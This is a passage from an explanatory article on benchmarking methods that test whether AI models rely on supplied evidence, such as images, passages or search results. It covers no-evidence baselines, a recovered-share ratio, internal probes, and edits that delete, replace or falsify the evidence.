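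Their other main argument is that no-image scores only help us interpret models' correct answers, and models answered about half the questions correctly. Biomedical experts examined 30 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors and attributed half to misreading the image. Thirty errors by one model is a small sample, but later results fit the argument. Gemini 3 Pro scored 16 points higher than o1 with images and 17 points lower without them, so better guessing alone can't explain its higher score with images.

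### Removing the image silently or asking for a guess

When Burgess and colleagues removed the images, they told the models to ignore any mention of an image and try their best. Many evaluators use instructions like this. Asadi and colleagues tested whether such instructions make a difference by running GPT-5.1 without images, first saying nothing about the missing image, and separately telling the model that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess and give its reasons.

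GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when it was asked to guess than when the images were silently removed. On MMMU-Pro, silent removal gave the higher score in 23 of the 30 subjects and instructed guessing in 5, with 2 ties. If neither condition had an advantage, a split at least this uneven among the 28 untied subjects would occur only about once in 1,100 tries. The difference is therefore probably real, and a test that asks for guesses can make a benchmark look more dependent on its images than it is.

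Asadi and colleagues think a model reasons cautiously from the question's text when it is told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if it has the image. They found that models do exploit knowledge of particular benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. But GPT-5.1's prompts named the benchmark in both conditions, so naming it doesn't explain why the model's scores differed.

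There are simpler explanations than a separate way of reasoning about absent images. The added instruction might make the model more cautious, so it declines more often or avoids an answer it can't justify. "Take your best guess" might also lead it to reason less. And the instruction contradicts the rest of the prompt, which still says to answer from the image.

Asking for a best guess with reasons while the image is present could test whether the instruction lowers accuracy. If accuracy fell there too, the instruction would explain at least part of the drop. Counting declined answers separately would show how much of the drop comes from caution.

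The wording of the instruction probably matters too. Burgess and colleagues told the older o1 to ignore mentions of an image, and it scored higher on MicroVQA without images than GPT-5.1 did when the images were silently removed. The models and prompts differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some instructions don't lower the score much.

If a model can reliably answer a question without the image under any prompt, a correct answer to that question doesn't show that the model used the image. It therefore makes sense to run both versions, especially as guessing did better in five subjects. But evaluators can't simply count every question the model got right at least once, because a model that picks at random from five options on both tries will be right at least once on 36% of questions.

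### Looking inside open models

A model's internal computations might reveal when it is behaving as though it has an image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, two models whose internals researchers can inspect. They were interested in cases where the model has an image but answers as it would have without one.

Nobody can observe this directly, so they used a proxy. They ran each question with and without the image. They labelled the answer the model gave with the image "mirage-like" if it gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if, when run without the image, it said it couldn't answer. They also had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times and looked for questions where different wordings led to different labels. This gave them pairs of responses about the same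 image and almost the same question.

They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from the numbers a model computes at one of its layers. On individual benchmarks, the standard probe trained on these pairs reached 57–75% accuracy, and a classifier that saw only the words of the responses reached 45–67%. Chance was 50%. The probe did better in every comparison, but by only about one percentage point on one benchmark. The internal signal therefore seems to contain some information beyond the wording, but not a lot.

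A different kind of probe, which used the difference between the model's internal states with and without the image, was up to 98% accurate. The labels also come from comparing those two runs, which makes the result less impressive. When a model gives nearly the same response in both, its internal states will probably be similar too, and the probe may just be detecting that similarity.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the visual input. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions reveal little. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the mirage-like cases there as ones a person would need the image to answer, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. The researchers reason that VQA-RAD's mirages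 must therefore mostly be of the second kind, and that one kind is easier for a probe to detect than a mixture.

Another of their results fits this explanation less well. If mixing the two kinds makes detection harder, training separate probes on questions that do and don't seem to need the image should help, but accuracy stayed around 60%. Ben-Levi and colleagues respond that a model may need different things from an image than a person does. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis based on correlations, and testing it would require experiments that alter the model's internal states.

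A more basic problem is that the labels could be wrong for a model like the invented Model C, which can answer most of the questions without the evidence but uses the evidence when it has it. If Model C gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, the proxy would wrongly label that answer mirage-like. So evaluators can't yet use the probes to determine whether a particular answer came from the image. The probes also don't show why asking for a guess lowers GPT-5.1's score, since they didn't include a comparison of the two instructions.

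### Text benchmarks and new knowledge

No-evidence runs work the same way for text. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from long United Nations reports in six languages. The reports are public, so models may have seen them in training. On questions about a detail in a single paragraph, twelve models averaged 73% when given the report.

Suppose that a model with that average got 30% right without the report. The meaning of that score would depend on the question format. Li and colleagues describe these questions as multiple choice. If each had four options, chance would be 25%, and correcting for it would lower the ratio from 0.41 to about 0.10, so nearly all of the corrected score would depend on the report. If the model had to write its own answers, chance would be close to zero, and the same 30% would point to substantial recall or well-informed guessing.

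Another approach is to write questions that models can't answer from memory. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in CL-bench, which has 1,899 tasks based on 500 supplied contexts. Experts invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country. They also changed real historical events and scientific definitions, and used recent or obscure documents. A model that relies on memory will often lack the necessary facts or have the wrong ones.

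Without the contexts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. This supports the claim that the tasks depend on the contexts, but strict grading also lowers the score. Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes/no criteria, and a response must meet all of them. If a model without the context met each criterion three-quarters of the time, independently of the others, it would still solve fewer than 1% of the tasks (0.75^16.6 ≈ 0.008). Real criteria aren't independent, but the example shows that a model can score near zero and still know something relevant. The share of individual criteria met without the context would be more informative.

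With the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the most of ten models in early 2026, and the average was 17.2%. Much stronger models have appeared since, and Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page follows the public leaderboard. These scores can't owe much to recall, but failures have several causes, so a model may fail a task even though it read and understood the material. Dou and colleagues found that the models ignored relevant parts of the context in 55–66% of failed responses, misapplied it in 60–66%, and broke formatting instructions in 33–46%. Many responses had more than one of these faults.

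Once a benchmark is public, even newly written contexts and questions can end up in the training data of later models, which can then memorize a fictional legal system as easily as a real one. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend private or regularly updated benchmarks. Evaluators who use a public benchmark need to repeat the no-evidence run with each new model, because an older model's score doesn't show what the new one has memorized.

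## Measuring how much a model gains from the evidence

The simplest measure of what the evidence contributes is the context gain, the score with the evidence minus the score without it. It can separate models with similar final scores. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions that models are supposed to answer by searching the web. Each model had four attempts at a question and got credit if any was right. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With tools, they reached 73.0% and 69.8%, gains of 28.5 and 49.4 points.

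The larger gain seems to reflect better searching. The same researchers had annotators write 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, and every model scored below 2% on these without tools. With tools, DeepSeek averaged 38.3% and MiniMax 28.0%, even though their average scores on BrowseComp were almost equal (61.4% and 60.4%). But a no-evidence run can still be needed when the questions are new. On *OKBench* (2025), a benchmark about recent news, even small models could beat the 25% chance level without the articles, because some of the stories had been running for months.

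Context gain is misleading when a model can already answer most of the questions without the evidence, because its score has little room to rise. On BrowseComp, MiniMax could gain at most 55.5 points and DeepSeek 79.6. MiniMax achieved 51% of its possible gain and DeepSeek 62%, a much smaller difference than the one between their actual gains in points.

A perfect score isn't always a realistic ceiling. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, tested models on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which a laser or similar driver compresses fuel until it ignites. Searching the literature raised the score of Gemma 4, a smaller model, from 34.7 to about 49 out of 100, but GPT-5.4's score rose only from 63.2 to about 64, which was not statistically significant. Radha and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps when it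 fills a gap in a model's knowledge.

GPT-5.4 still had almost 37 points to gain, so the maximum score wasn't limiting it. It may have already known what the articles contained and lost those points on calculations, which were the hardest type of question for every model. The search may also have missed the most useful articles. Another run with exactly the right documents would help distinguish these explanations.

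### Four matched conditions

The protocol that Xia built includes such a run. A model answers the same questions under four conditions, with the same instructions and grading:

- **No evidence:** the model sees only the question. Its score is S_no.
- **Full context:** the model sees the whole text, including passages that have nothing to do with the question.
- **Retrieved evidence:** the model sees only the few passages that a search program selects from the text.
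- **Oracle evidence:** the model sees only the passages that annotators marked as supporting the answer. Its score is S_oracle. "Oracle" means that the model gets help that a real system wouldn't have.

If S_c is the score with either the full context or the retrieved passages, the recovered share is

R = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

R is the model's gain from the evidence in the form being tested, divided by its gain from the annotated passages alone. R is 1 if the model does as well as it does with the annotated passages, and 0 if it gains nothing from the context.

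In Xia's example of two systems that both score 0.60 with evidence, X scores 0.10 without it and Y scores 0.50. If both reach 0.80 with the oracle passages, their recovered shares are

X: (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.50 / 0.70 ≈ 0.71

Y: (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.10 / 0.30 ≈ 0.33

X's context gain is five times Y's, but its recovered share is only about twice as large. If Y reached only 0.62 with the oracle passages, its share would be 0.10 / 0.12 ≈ 0.83, which is larger than X's. Y would then be getting most of the small benefit it can get from the evidence. An evaluator needs all three scores to tell these cases apart.

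The formula needs no correction for chance, because the correction from the previous section would cancel out. But S_no still depends on whether the evaluator removes the evidence without telling the model or asks the model to guess. If a model declines to answer without the evidence, S_no falls and R usually rises.

R also describes results across a set of questions rather than any single answer. A text that corrects 30 wrong answers and makes 10 correct ones wrong produces the same gain as a text that corrects 20 and changes no others. To find out whether a particular answer depended on the evidence, evaluators have to change the evidence for that question.

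### When the ratio breaks down

R is invalid if the oracle score is no higher than the no-evidence score. Suppose a model scores 0.70 without evidence, 0.65 with the oracle passages and 0.60 with the full text. The formula gives −0.10 / −0.05 = 2, as if the model had recovered twice the available benefit, when the text made it worse. A small positive denominator makes R sensitive to single answers. If the oracle passages add 0.05 on a set of 200 questions, the gain is only ten questions, so one more correct answer with the full text raises R by 0.1.

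This problem arises with the invented Model C, which knows most of the answers but defers to the passages. C reads every passage, but its no-evidence and oracle scores are nearly equal, so we can learn almost nothing about C from R. Xia therefore presents R as a measure of behaviour. It measures how scores change with the available evidence, not what happens inside the model.

Xia calculated R for groups of similar questions, discarded the invalid groups and averaged the rest. One dataset came from HotpotQA, whose questions are "multi-hop", meaning the reader has to combine facts from different passages. For the three main models, 9 or 10 of its 38 groups were invalid. All of these contained comparison questions, on which the models scored 0.70 to 0.78 without passages. Such questions often name both candidate answers, which probably makes the right one easy to guess.

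The discarded groups held only 13 to 16 of the 200 questions, so leaving them out probably didn't change the overall conclusion. Another weakness is that many groups contain just one or two questions, yet each counts as much in the average as a group with dozens.

R can exceed 1 because the annotated passages may leave out something useful. On Xia's synthetic dataset, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0 without evidence, 0.909 with the oracle passages and 0.981 with the retrieved ones, so R was 1.08. The retrieved text can include neighboring sentences that make the annotated passage easier to understand.

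R falls below 0 when a model does worse with the context than without it. *LiveBrowseComp* produced an extreme drop by removing from a searchable collection every document that supported the right answer. MiniMax M2.5 scored 8.0% when it searched this collection, compared with 44.5% without searching. All six models tested did worse with the search than without it.

Before averaging, Xia set values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. This makes the results easier to read as shares, but it can hide harm. For example, two groups with values of −0.4 and 0.8 average 0.2 before the adjustment and 0.4 after it.

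### Full text against retrieved passages

Xia tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 8 and 24 billion parameters. The test used 200 synthetic questions, 200 from HotpotQA and 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop benchmark. Each model answered every question under four conditions, giving 18,000 answers in total. The score was F1, which gives partial credit for words that an answer shares with the reference answer. The search program picked three short chunks of text by matching words in the question.

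The table gives the average recovered share for each model.

| Model | Synthetic: full | Synthetic: retrieved | HotpotQA: full | HotpotQA: retrieved | 2Wiki: full | 2Wiki: retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 98% | 91% | 64% | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 99% | 79% | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Gemma3-12B | 52% | 84% | 72% | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 76% | 94% | 74% | 57% | 37% | 25% |
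| Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 63% | 100% | 81% | 54% | 60% | 31% |

Every model did better with retrieved passages on the synthetic questions and better with the full text on both multi-hop datasets. The plain scores, which include the questions from invalid groups, show the same pattern. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.241 without evidence, 0.590 with retrieved passages, 0.733 with the full text and 0.767 with the oracle passages.

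Much of the reversal comes from the search program, which found all the supporting passages for only 54% of the HotpotQA questions and 37% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. A multi-hop question often leads to a person or place it doesn't name, so a search for the question's words can easily miss the passage that contains the last fact.

Better retrieval narrowed the gap between retrieved chunks and the full text. When Xia selected 16 chunks by meaning instead of three by wording, Gemma's share on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 22% to 36%, almost the same as with the full text. In another test, where a second model reordered the search results, Llama scored 0.657 on HotpotQA, slightly above its 0.649 with the full text. The 0.657 came from the best of seven settings, chosen on the same questions, so the true figure is probably a little lower. Still, the full text's advantage seems to come largely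 from passages the search missed.

### The same evidence in a longer text

To measure the effect of length, Xia generated another 3,200 synthetic questions with texts of about 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With the full text, Qwen2.5-14B's recovered share fell from 100% at 4,000 tokens to 60%, 30% and 16% at the longer lengths. With retrieved passages, it stayed at 100%. Qwen3-14B had almost the same results. Gemma3-12B's share fell from 79% to 16% with the full text and stayed at about 84% with retrieved passages.

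The position of the evidence also mattered. In the longest texts, both Qwen models recovered everything when the evidence was in the last tenth, and Gemma recovered 75%. All three recovered about half when it was in the tenth before that, and 11% or less when it was earlier.

Xia interprets this as a failure to use evidence in long texts. But the results would look much the same if the software had cut off the beginning of each text and passed only about the last 4,800 tokens to the model. The model would then see all of the shortest texts, 60% of the 8,000-token texts, 30% of the 16,000-token texts and 15% of the longest. Xia reports setting the limit at 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented any cutting in all but the longest texts, so the cause is uncertain. The synthetic results in the table could have the same problem, because they use texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

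In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant essays between the evidence and the question, and asked models to recite the evidence to check whether they could retrieve it. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could recite the evidence word for word for 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with the short versions. Length can therefore hurt accuracy even when the model has access to all the evidence.

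The effect varied widely among the commercial models Du and colleagues tested, all of which are now old. With blank space as the filler, GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points on any of the four tasks. Gemini gained 6 to 9 points on mathematics, while Claude 3.5 lost up to 68 points on MMLU.

### Newer models and imperfect oracles

Xia's models are small compared with current frontier systems. In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, some much stronger than Xia's, under the same kinds of conditions. They used 1,452 questions about charts, tables and page layouts in PDF documents, and supplied the pages as images. They didn't calculate recovered shares, but we can do so from their scores.

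| Model | No evidence | Oracle pages | Share recovered, three retrieved pages | Share recovered, all pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 81.7% | 89% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 80.2% | 87% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 70.5% | 68% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1% | 39.1% | 92% | 55% |

The two strongest models in the table recovered nearly all of the benefit from complete documents. Gemma 3 12B, which Xia also tested, recovered only about half, so Xia's figures for full texts probably understate what current frontier models can do. The comparison is rough, because models read documents longer than eight pages in batches and then combined their findings. A third of the benchmark's questions also come from single-page documents, which raises every share because the retrieved, complete and oracle versions are all the same page.

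Gemma recovered a slightly larger share from retrieved pages than Opus 5.5 did, but its accuracy with those pages was 37.1%, compared with 74.9% for Opus. R compares a model with its own performance on the oracle pages, so a model that reads poorly can still have a high share. R therefore can't replace the scores in a ranking of models.

The oracle score isn't an upper limit on what a model could answer from the evidence, either. When Sourati and colleagues added typed copies of the tables to the oracle pages, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 13 points on table questions overall, and from 27.7% to 68.5% on tables from financial reports. A model could therefore recover all of its oracle advantage on the original pages and still fail to read most of the tables.

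R also depends on whether the annotators found the right passages. Xia kept only the HotpotQA questions whose supporting facts could be matched reliably to passages, so the results may not hold for questions with more ambiguous evidence.

### When the training data are known

A no-evidence score shows what a model can answer, but not whether the answer was in its training data. Outsiders usually can't check, because companies rarely publish that data. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (*NanoKnow*, 2026) avoided this problem by using nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public collection of about 97 million web documents.

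They took questions from SQuAD and from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and looked for each answer in the collection. When they found a match, another language model checked whether the surrounding text answered the question. This method found answers to 71% of the SQuAD questions and 66% of the Natural Questions. The search could have missed some answers, but probably not many that the models had learned. Without passages, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters answered only 1.5% of the remaining SQuAD questions and 0.8% of the remaining Natural Questions.

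The same model did better on SQuAD with the original passages, but its accuracy still depended on what it had seen in training. These figures require an exact match with a reference answer:

| SQuAD questions | Without passage | With passage | Context gain | Gain as share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer found in training data | 11.4% | 67.2% | 55.8 points | 63% |
| Answer not found | 1.5% | 55.4% | 53.9 points | 55% |

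Gu and colleagues conclude that a model's own knowledge and the passage complement each other. Measured in points, however, the passage helped about equally with familiar and unfamiliar answers, and most of the score gap between the two seen with the passage was already there without it. The passage helped more with familiar answers only when the gain was measured as a share of the possible improvement.

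Recall of the answers doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. If the model correctly answered the 11.4% of questions it already knew, and read the passages for the rest as successfully as it did when the answers were new to it, it would score about 60%, not 67%. Familiarity with a subject may make a passage easier to read, as Tighidet and colleagues' experiment with replaced names and numbers also suggests, but the familiar questions may simply be easier. Wording also matters, because the gap shrinks from 11.8 points to 4.8 when an LLM judge grades the answers.

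Without passages, the larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in over 50 training documents as when it appeared in only one to five. With passages, accuracy rose less steeply with the number of such documents, especially on SQuAD. Passages therefore seem to help most with facts that a model has rarely seen.

Gu and colleagues also report that smaller models benefit more from passages. On Natural Questions, a passage multiplied the accuracy of the smallest models by 2.4, from about 1% to about 2%, and that of the largest by 1.9, from 28% to 52%. In percentage points, however, the largest models gained about 25 times as much. A ratio exaggerates the gain of a model that starts near zero, and a difference can understate the gain of a model that starts near its ceiling.

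Irrelevant passages reduced the benefit of the evidence. One 1.9-billion-parameter model was tested on familiar Natural Questions, whose answers had all appeared in its training data. The judge marked it right on 22.6% of them without a passage and on 49.2% with a passage containing the answer. If that passage serves as the oracle, adding one irrelevant passage between it and the question lowers R from 1 to 0.83, and adding four lowers it to 0.57. With only an irrelevant passage, accuracy was 19.4%, lower than with no passage, so R was −0.12.

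## Testing an answer by changing its evidence

Evaluators can test whether an answer came from the evidence by changing the evidence and asking the question again. If it did, the answer should change when the decisive part changes and stay the same when an irrelevant part changes.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) sorts edits to the evidence by whether they should change a supported answer. Rewording a passage or adding an irrelevant sentence should leave the answer unchanged, while deleting a needed fact or changing a value, a relation or the scope of a statement should change it. In one example, the evidence names Mara Lin as the founder of the Cedar Museum and gives her birthplace as Bellhaven. A model that still answers "Bellhaven" once the birthplace passage is deleted has no support for that answer.

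For the canal question, a careful reader who uses only the passage would respond like this:

| Change to the passage | Response |
|---|---|
| "ten years later" becomes "a decade later" | 1869 |
| "in November" becomes "in October" | 1869 |
| "ten years later" becomes "thirty-seven years later" | 1896 |
| The sentence about the first ships disappears | The passage doesn't say |

A good test needs both decisive and harmless edits. A model that recalls 1869 from memory passes the first two rows and fails the last two. A model that picks at random will often change its answer after a decisive edit, but just as often after a harmless one.

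Asking a model which source it used would be easier than changing its evidence, but its report may not reflect later changes to the document. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), models read the sentence "The capital of France is Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo". Before asking about the source, the researchers deleted that sentence from the models' stored record of the conversation or replaced it with an irrelevant fact. Every model still attributed the answer to the document. These reports may be accurate about where the answer came from, because the sentence was there when the models answered, but an evaluator can't use them to check whether the current document supports the answer.

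### Deleting a needed fact

In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tested deletion on 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition. Each puzzle gives examples (16 on average) in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and asks the solver to translate new phrases. The examples are supposed to contain everything a solver needs.

Some examples matter more than others. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third of six examples contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two of the eight questions involve that word. Majmudar and Filatova measure this with a Question Damage Score. For example j, the score is

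D_Q(j) = the number of questions that involve a word found in example j and in no other example

A question involves a word if the word appears in the question or in its reference answer. The third example in the Pali puzzle has a score of 2. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example has a score above zero.

The researchers made two shortened versions of each puzzle, one without the highest-scoring example and one without a random example. They told three models to use only the information in the puzzle and to answer "N/A" when a question couldn't be solved. A careful solver would answer "N/A" to the questions that had become unsolvable and answer the others as before.

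With abstentions counted as wrong, removing the highest-scoring example lowered accuracy only slightly, from 73.0% to 66.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 42.5% to 40.6% for GPT-5.4 and from 31.3% to 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only Gemini's drop was statistically significant. But these averages couldn't have fallen far, because most questions in a puzzle don't need the deleted example. In the Pali puzzle, getting both damaged questions wrong would lower the score by at most 25 points.

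The abstentions are more informative. After the targeted deletion, GPT-5.4 didn't abstain on any puzzle it had answered before, and Gemini abstained on two. Claude abstained or returned nothing on 11, but it did the same on 10 after a random deletion, so the missing word doesn't seem to have been the reason. Claude had also failed to answer 13 of the complete puzzles, but it answered nine of those after the targeted deletion.

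Majmudar and Filatova also gave Gemini each original puzzle with its answers and asked whether those answers were still valid for the shortened version. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini said that a deletion had made the answers invalid, yet it scored at least as well on the shortened puzzle as on the full one. Of these, it scored zero both times on one and improved on seven, including a Cherokee puzzle where its score rose from 70% to 90%.

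These rises don't prove that Gemini wasn't using the examples, because its scores also changed when they shouldn't have. On a puzzle about Ulwa, its score fell from 100% to 60% after a deletion it had judged harmless. Each version had only one run, so some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance.

Prior knowledge probably explains some of the unchanged scores. Gemini answered everything correctly in the Welsh and Swedish puzzles before and after the targeted deletion, and it presumably knows both languages. The puzzles are also public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. With all the examples removed, the three models still averaged between 15% and 27%.

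Valid inference is another explanation, and the Pali puzzle shows how it could work. Gemini scored 88%, or seven out of eight, both with and without the third example, so it must have answered at least one of the two damaged questions correctly. One of these asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*. The puzzle gives the words for "king", "village" and "god", and another example shows that the ending *-assa* marks a possessor. The only unknown word is *hoti*, and "is" fits, giving "the king is the god of the village". A solver can then use *hoti* in the other damaged question, which asks for a Pali sentence containing "is".

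The Question Damage Score misses this route to the answer because it checks for each word only in the examples, and the word is still in a question. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that matching whole words gives only an approximation of what a puzzle's examples reveal. A correct answer after a deletion is therefore evidence of memory or luck only if the answer can't be worked out from what remains.

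### Replacing the evidence

An evaluator can also replace the evidence with something else. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) did this with three versions of an agent that searches medical sources before answering. All three started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and learned to imitate good examples. Two were then trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others. One earned its accuracy reward for any correct final answer, while the other earned it only if the answer was correct and the sources it cited supported every claim in its summary of the evidence.

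The researchers then replaced the agents' search results with results for other, randomly chosen questions. In a third condition, they replaced the original results with a note that the search had found nothing relevant.

| Training | Normal results | Irrelevant results | No results | Drop with irrelevant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.64% | 61.25% | 57.88% | 8.39 points |
| Rewarded for final answers | 74.56% | 69.38% | 67.75% | 5.18 points |
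| Rewarded for evidence use | 75.12% | 58.50% | 54.63% | 16.62 points |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent rewarded for final answers largely ignores its search results, while the agent rewarded for evidence use depends on them. The comparison does support the claim that one agent depends on the results more than the other, since the two were almost equally accurate with normal results but 11 points apart with irrelevant ones.

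The exact drops are less certain, because each seems to compare scores on two different sets of questions. The altered conditions used 800 questions, but the normal scores are identical to the averages the paper reports for the much larger full benchmarks. The normal scores can't come from the 800 questions alone, because no whole number of correct answers out of 800 gives 74.56%.

A small drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that an agent ignores its evidence. An agent that already knows more of the answers loses less accuracy when its evidence is changed, as with the invented Model C. Rewarding final answers raised this agent's accuracy without search results from 57.88% to 67.75%, so it may have read its results but needed them less often.

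The large drop of 16.62 points is ambiguous too. The agents were instructed to say if the evidence was insufficient, but the benchmark gives no credit for that response, so some of the drop may come from appropriate caution rather than wrong answers. Training made this agent rely more on the evidence, but it still answered 58.50% of the questions correctly when given irrelevant results, about twice the chance level of 27%.

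Replacing the evidence with irrelevant text shows whether an answer changes, but not what it should change to. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) instead uses questions whose answer appears in the supporting paragraphs, and replaces every occurrence with a false answer of the same type, such as one city with another. It keeps an item only if a second model gives the original answer from the original text and the false answer from the edited text. If the model under test then switches to the false answer, the edit is almost certainly the reason, since a confused or guessing model would rarely choose that answer.

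This procedure works only when the answer appears word for word in the passage. It would fail on the canal passage, which never mentions 1869. Someone would have to notice that the answer depends on "ten years later" and change that phrase instead.

### When the passage contradicts what the model knows

A false replacement may contradict what the model already knows. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) studied this with 3,629 questions about dated news events and six models from 2024 and 2025. They first asked each question without a passage to see which ones each model could already answer. They then gave the model a passage that supported the right answer, supported a particular wrong answer, or contained neither answer. The three passages were similar in length.

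The correct response to a false passage depends on the model's instructions. If the model may use only the passage, it should give the passage's false answer. Lai and Huang's main prompt allowed both the passage and prior knowledge, and instructed the model to give the answer it believed correct if the two conflicted. Under that prompt, a model that can answer correctly without the passage should give the same answer with it.

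The models often didn't. The table gives the share of questions about events before their training cutoffs on which they adopted the passage's false answer. "Known" questions are those the model had answered correctly without a passage.

| Model | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 91.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 76.4% |
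| o4-mini | 21.9% | 53.8% |

The middle column shows what a no-evidence run misses. DeepSeek-V3 could answer all of its known questions from memory, but a false passage changed its answer to the planted one on 63% of them. On those questions it behaved like Model C, which gives the passage's answer.

The instructions strongly affected this tendency. A second prompt told models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but to treat it as their primary basis for answering. On the same older events, this prompt raised o4-mini's adoption of false answers from 33.9% to 87.0%, and GPT-5.1's from 42.7% to 74.8%. When asked whom Joe Biden had picked to lead the US health department, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra under the first prompt and gave the passage's false answer, Julian Castro, under the second.

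A third prompt told the model that the passage might be misleading and that its own knowledge took priority. Under the checking prompt, GPT-5.1 had switched from a right answer to the false one on 552 questions. Under the warning, it answered 546 of these correctly. The questions and passages were the same, so how a model uses evidence isn't a fixed trait, and the results of a conflict test mean little unless the evaluator also reports the instructions.

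The quality of the passages also affects the results. Models could answer at most 10% of the questions about events after their cutoffs, so they should have followed true and false passages about equally often. But DeepSeek-V3 adopted 93.4% of the false answers and only 82.7% of the true ones, and three of the other five models also followed false passages more often. The most likely reason is that the false passages stated their answers more clearly. A language model wrote all the passages and graded the responses. A second model mostly agreed with its grades, but no person checked them.

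Models abstained on 27% to 81% of the questions about recent events when the passage lacked the answer. GPT-4.1 mini abstained least often. It had answered fewer than 5% of these questions correctly without a passage, so most of its answers were probably guesses.

If altered evidence looks wrong, a model that normally reads may answer from memory instead and fail the test. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that models asked to reason from a false premise often fell back on what they had learned. But *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found that models given fake medical evidence mostly accepted it and rarely revised their answers. This finding agrees better with Lai and Huang's results.

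The tasks may explain the difference. The 2025 study's questions required models to combine a false premise with true facts from memory, whereas models can copy the false answer directly from a *FutureBench* passage. Evaluators can reduce the risk by inventing subjects or choosing ones the model can't answer questions about from memory. The Suez Canal is a poor subject for this kind of test, because a model may recognize 1896 as wrong.

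### Two hidden values behind one prompt

Bronder's tables avoid this conflict by each leaving out one entry, which the model can look up, instead of stating something false. Each table lists five candidates, and the model has to say which one qualifies, for example by having "yes" in every required field. According to the prompt, a missing entry means unknown, not "no".

Every prompt has two possible hidden values. With one, the candidate that seems to qualify is the only one that does, while with the other, a second candidate also qualifies and the correct response is that the table doesn't establish a single winner. A model that names a winner without looking up the value will be right in one case and wrong in the other. Better memory or cleverer use of the visible table can't improve its odds, because that table is the same in both cases.

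An evaluator can also detect an unsupported answer without knowing the hidden value. A program fills the gap with each permitted value in turn and works out the correct answer each time. If the correct answer changes, the visible table doesn't support naming a winner, even if the model happens to name the right one.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-32B gave such unsupported answers in 33 of 512 first responses, or 6.4%. Gemma 4 gave none, because it looked up the missing value all 512 times. The two runs used the same sampling settings but different prompt and tool-call formats, so the models may not account for the whole difference. Bronder didn't test whether Gemma would make the same lookup when the table was already complete. Of the 256 prompts, 31 led Qwen to an unsupported answer, but 29 of those did so in only one of two attempts. Qwen's unsupported answers therefore seem to depend more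 on chance in generating the response than on particular prompts.

In the separate test described in the first section, 11 of the 21 unsupported answers were right by luck, so ordinary grading would have counted them as successes.

Bronder then returned to the point at which Qwen had given each of the 33 unsupported answers and continued the conversation in three ways. One reply supplied a value that refuted the answer, another supplied a value that supported it, and the third supplied no value. The replies differed by a single character, whose meaning the prompt had explained. Qwen withdrew all 33 answers after the refuting value and kept all 33 after each of the other two replies.

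Qwen's answers changed when the relevant information required a different answer, and only then, as expected if it was using the evidence. Its original mistake was failing to look up a value it could use. However, the task only required looking up the character's meaning in the prompt, so the result may not extend to evidence that needs more interpretation.

### How pairing lowers the payoff of guessing

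Evaluators can also score two versions of an item together, giving credit only if the model gets both right. For example, one version of the canal passage could contain "ten years later" and the other "thirty-seven years later," making the correct answers 1869 and 1896. Both versions would have the same four years as options.
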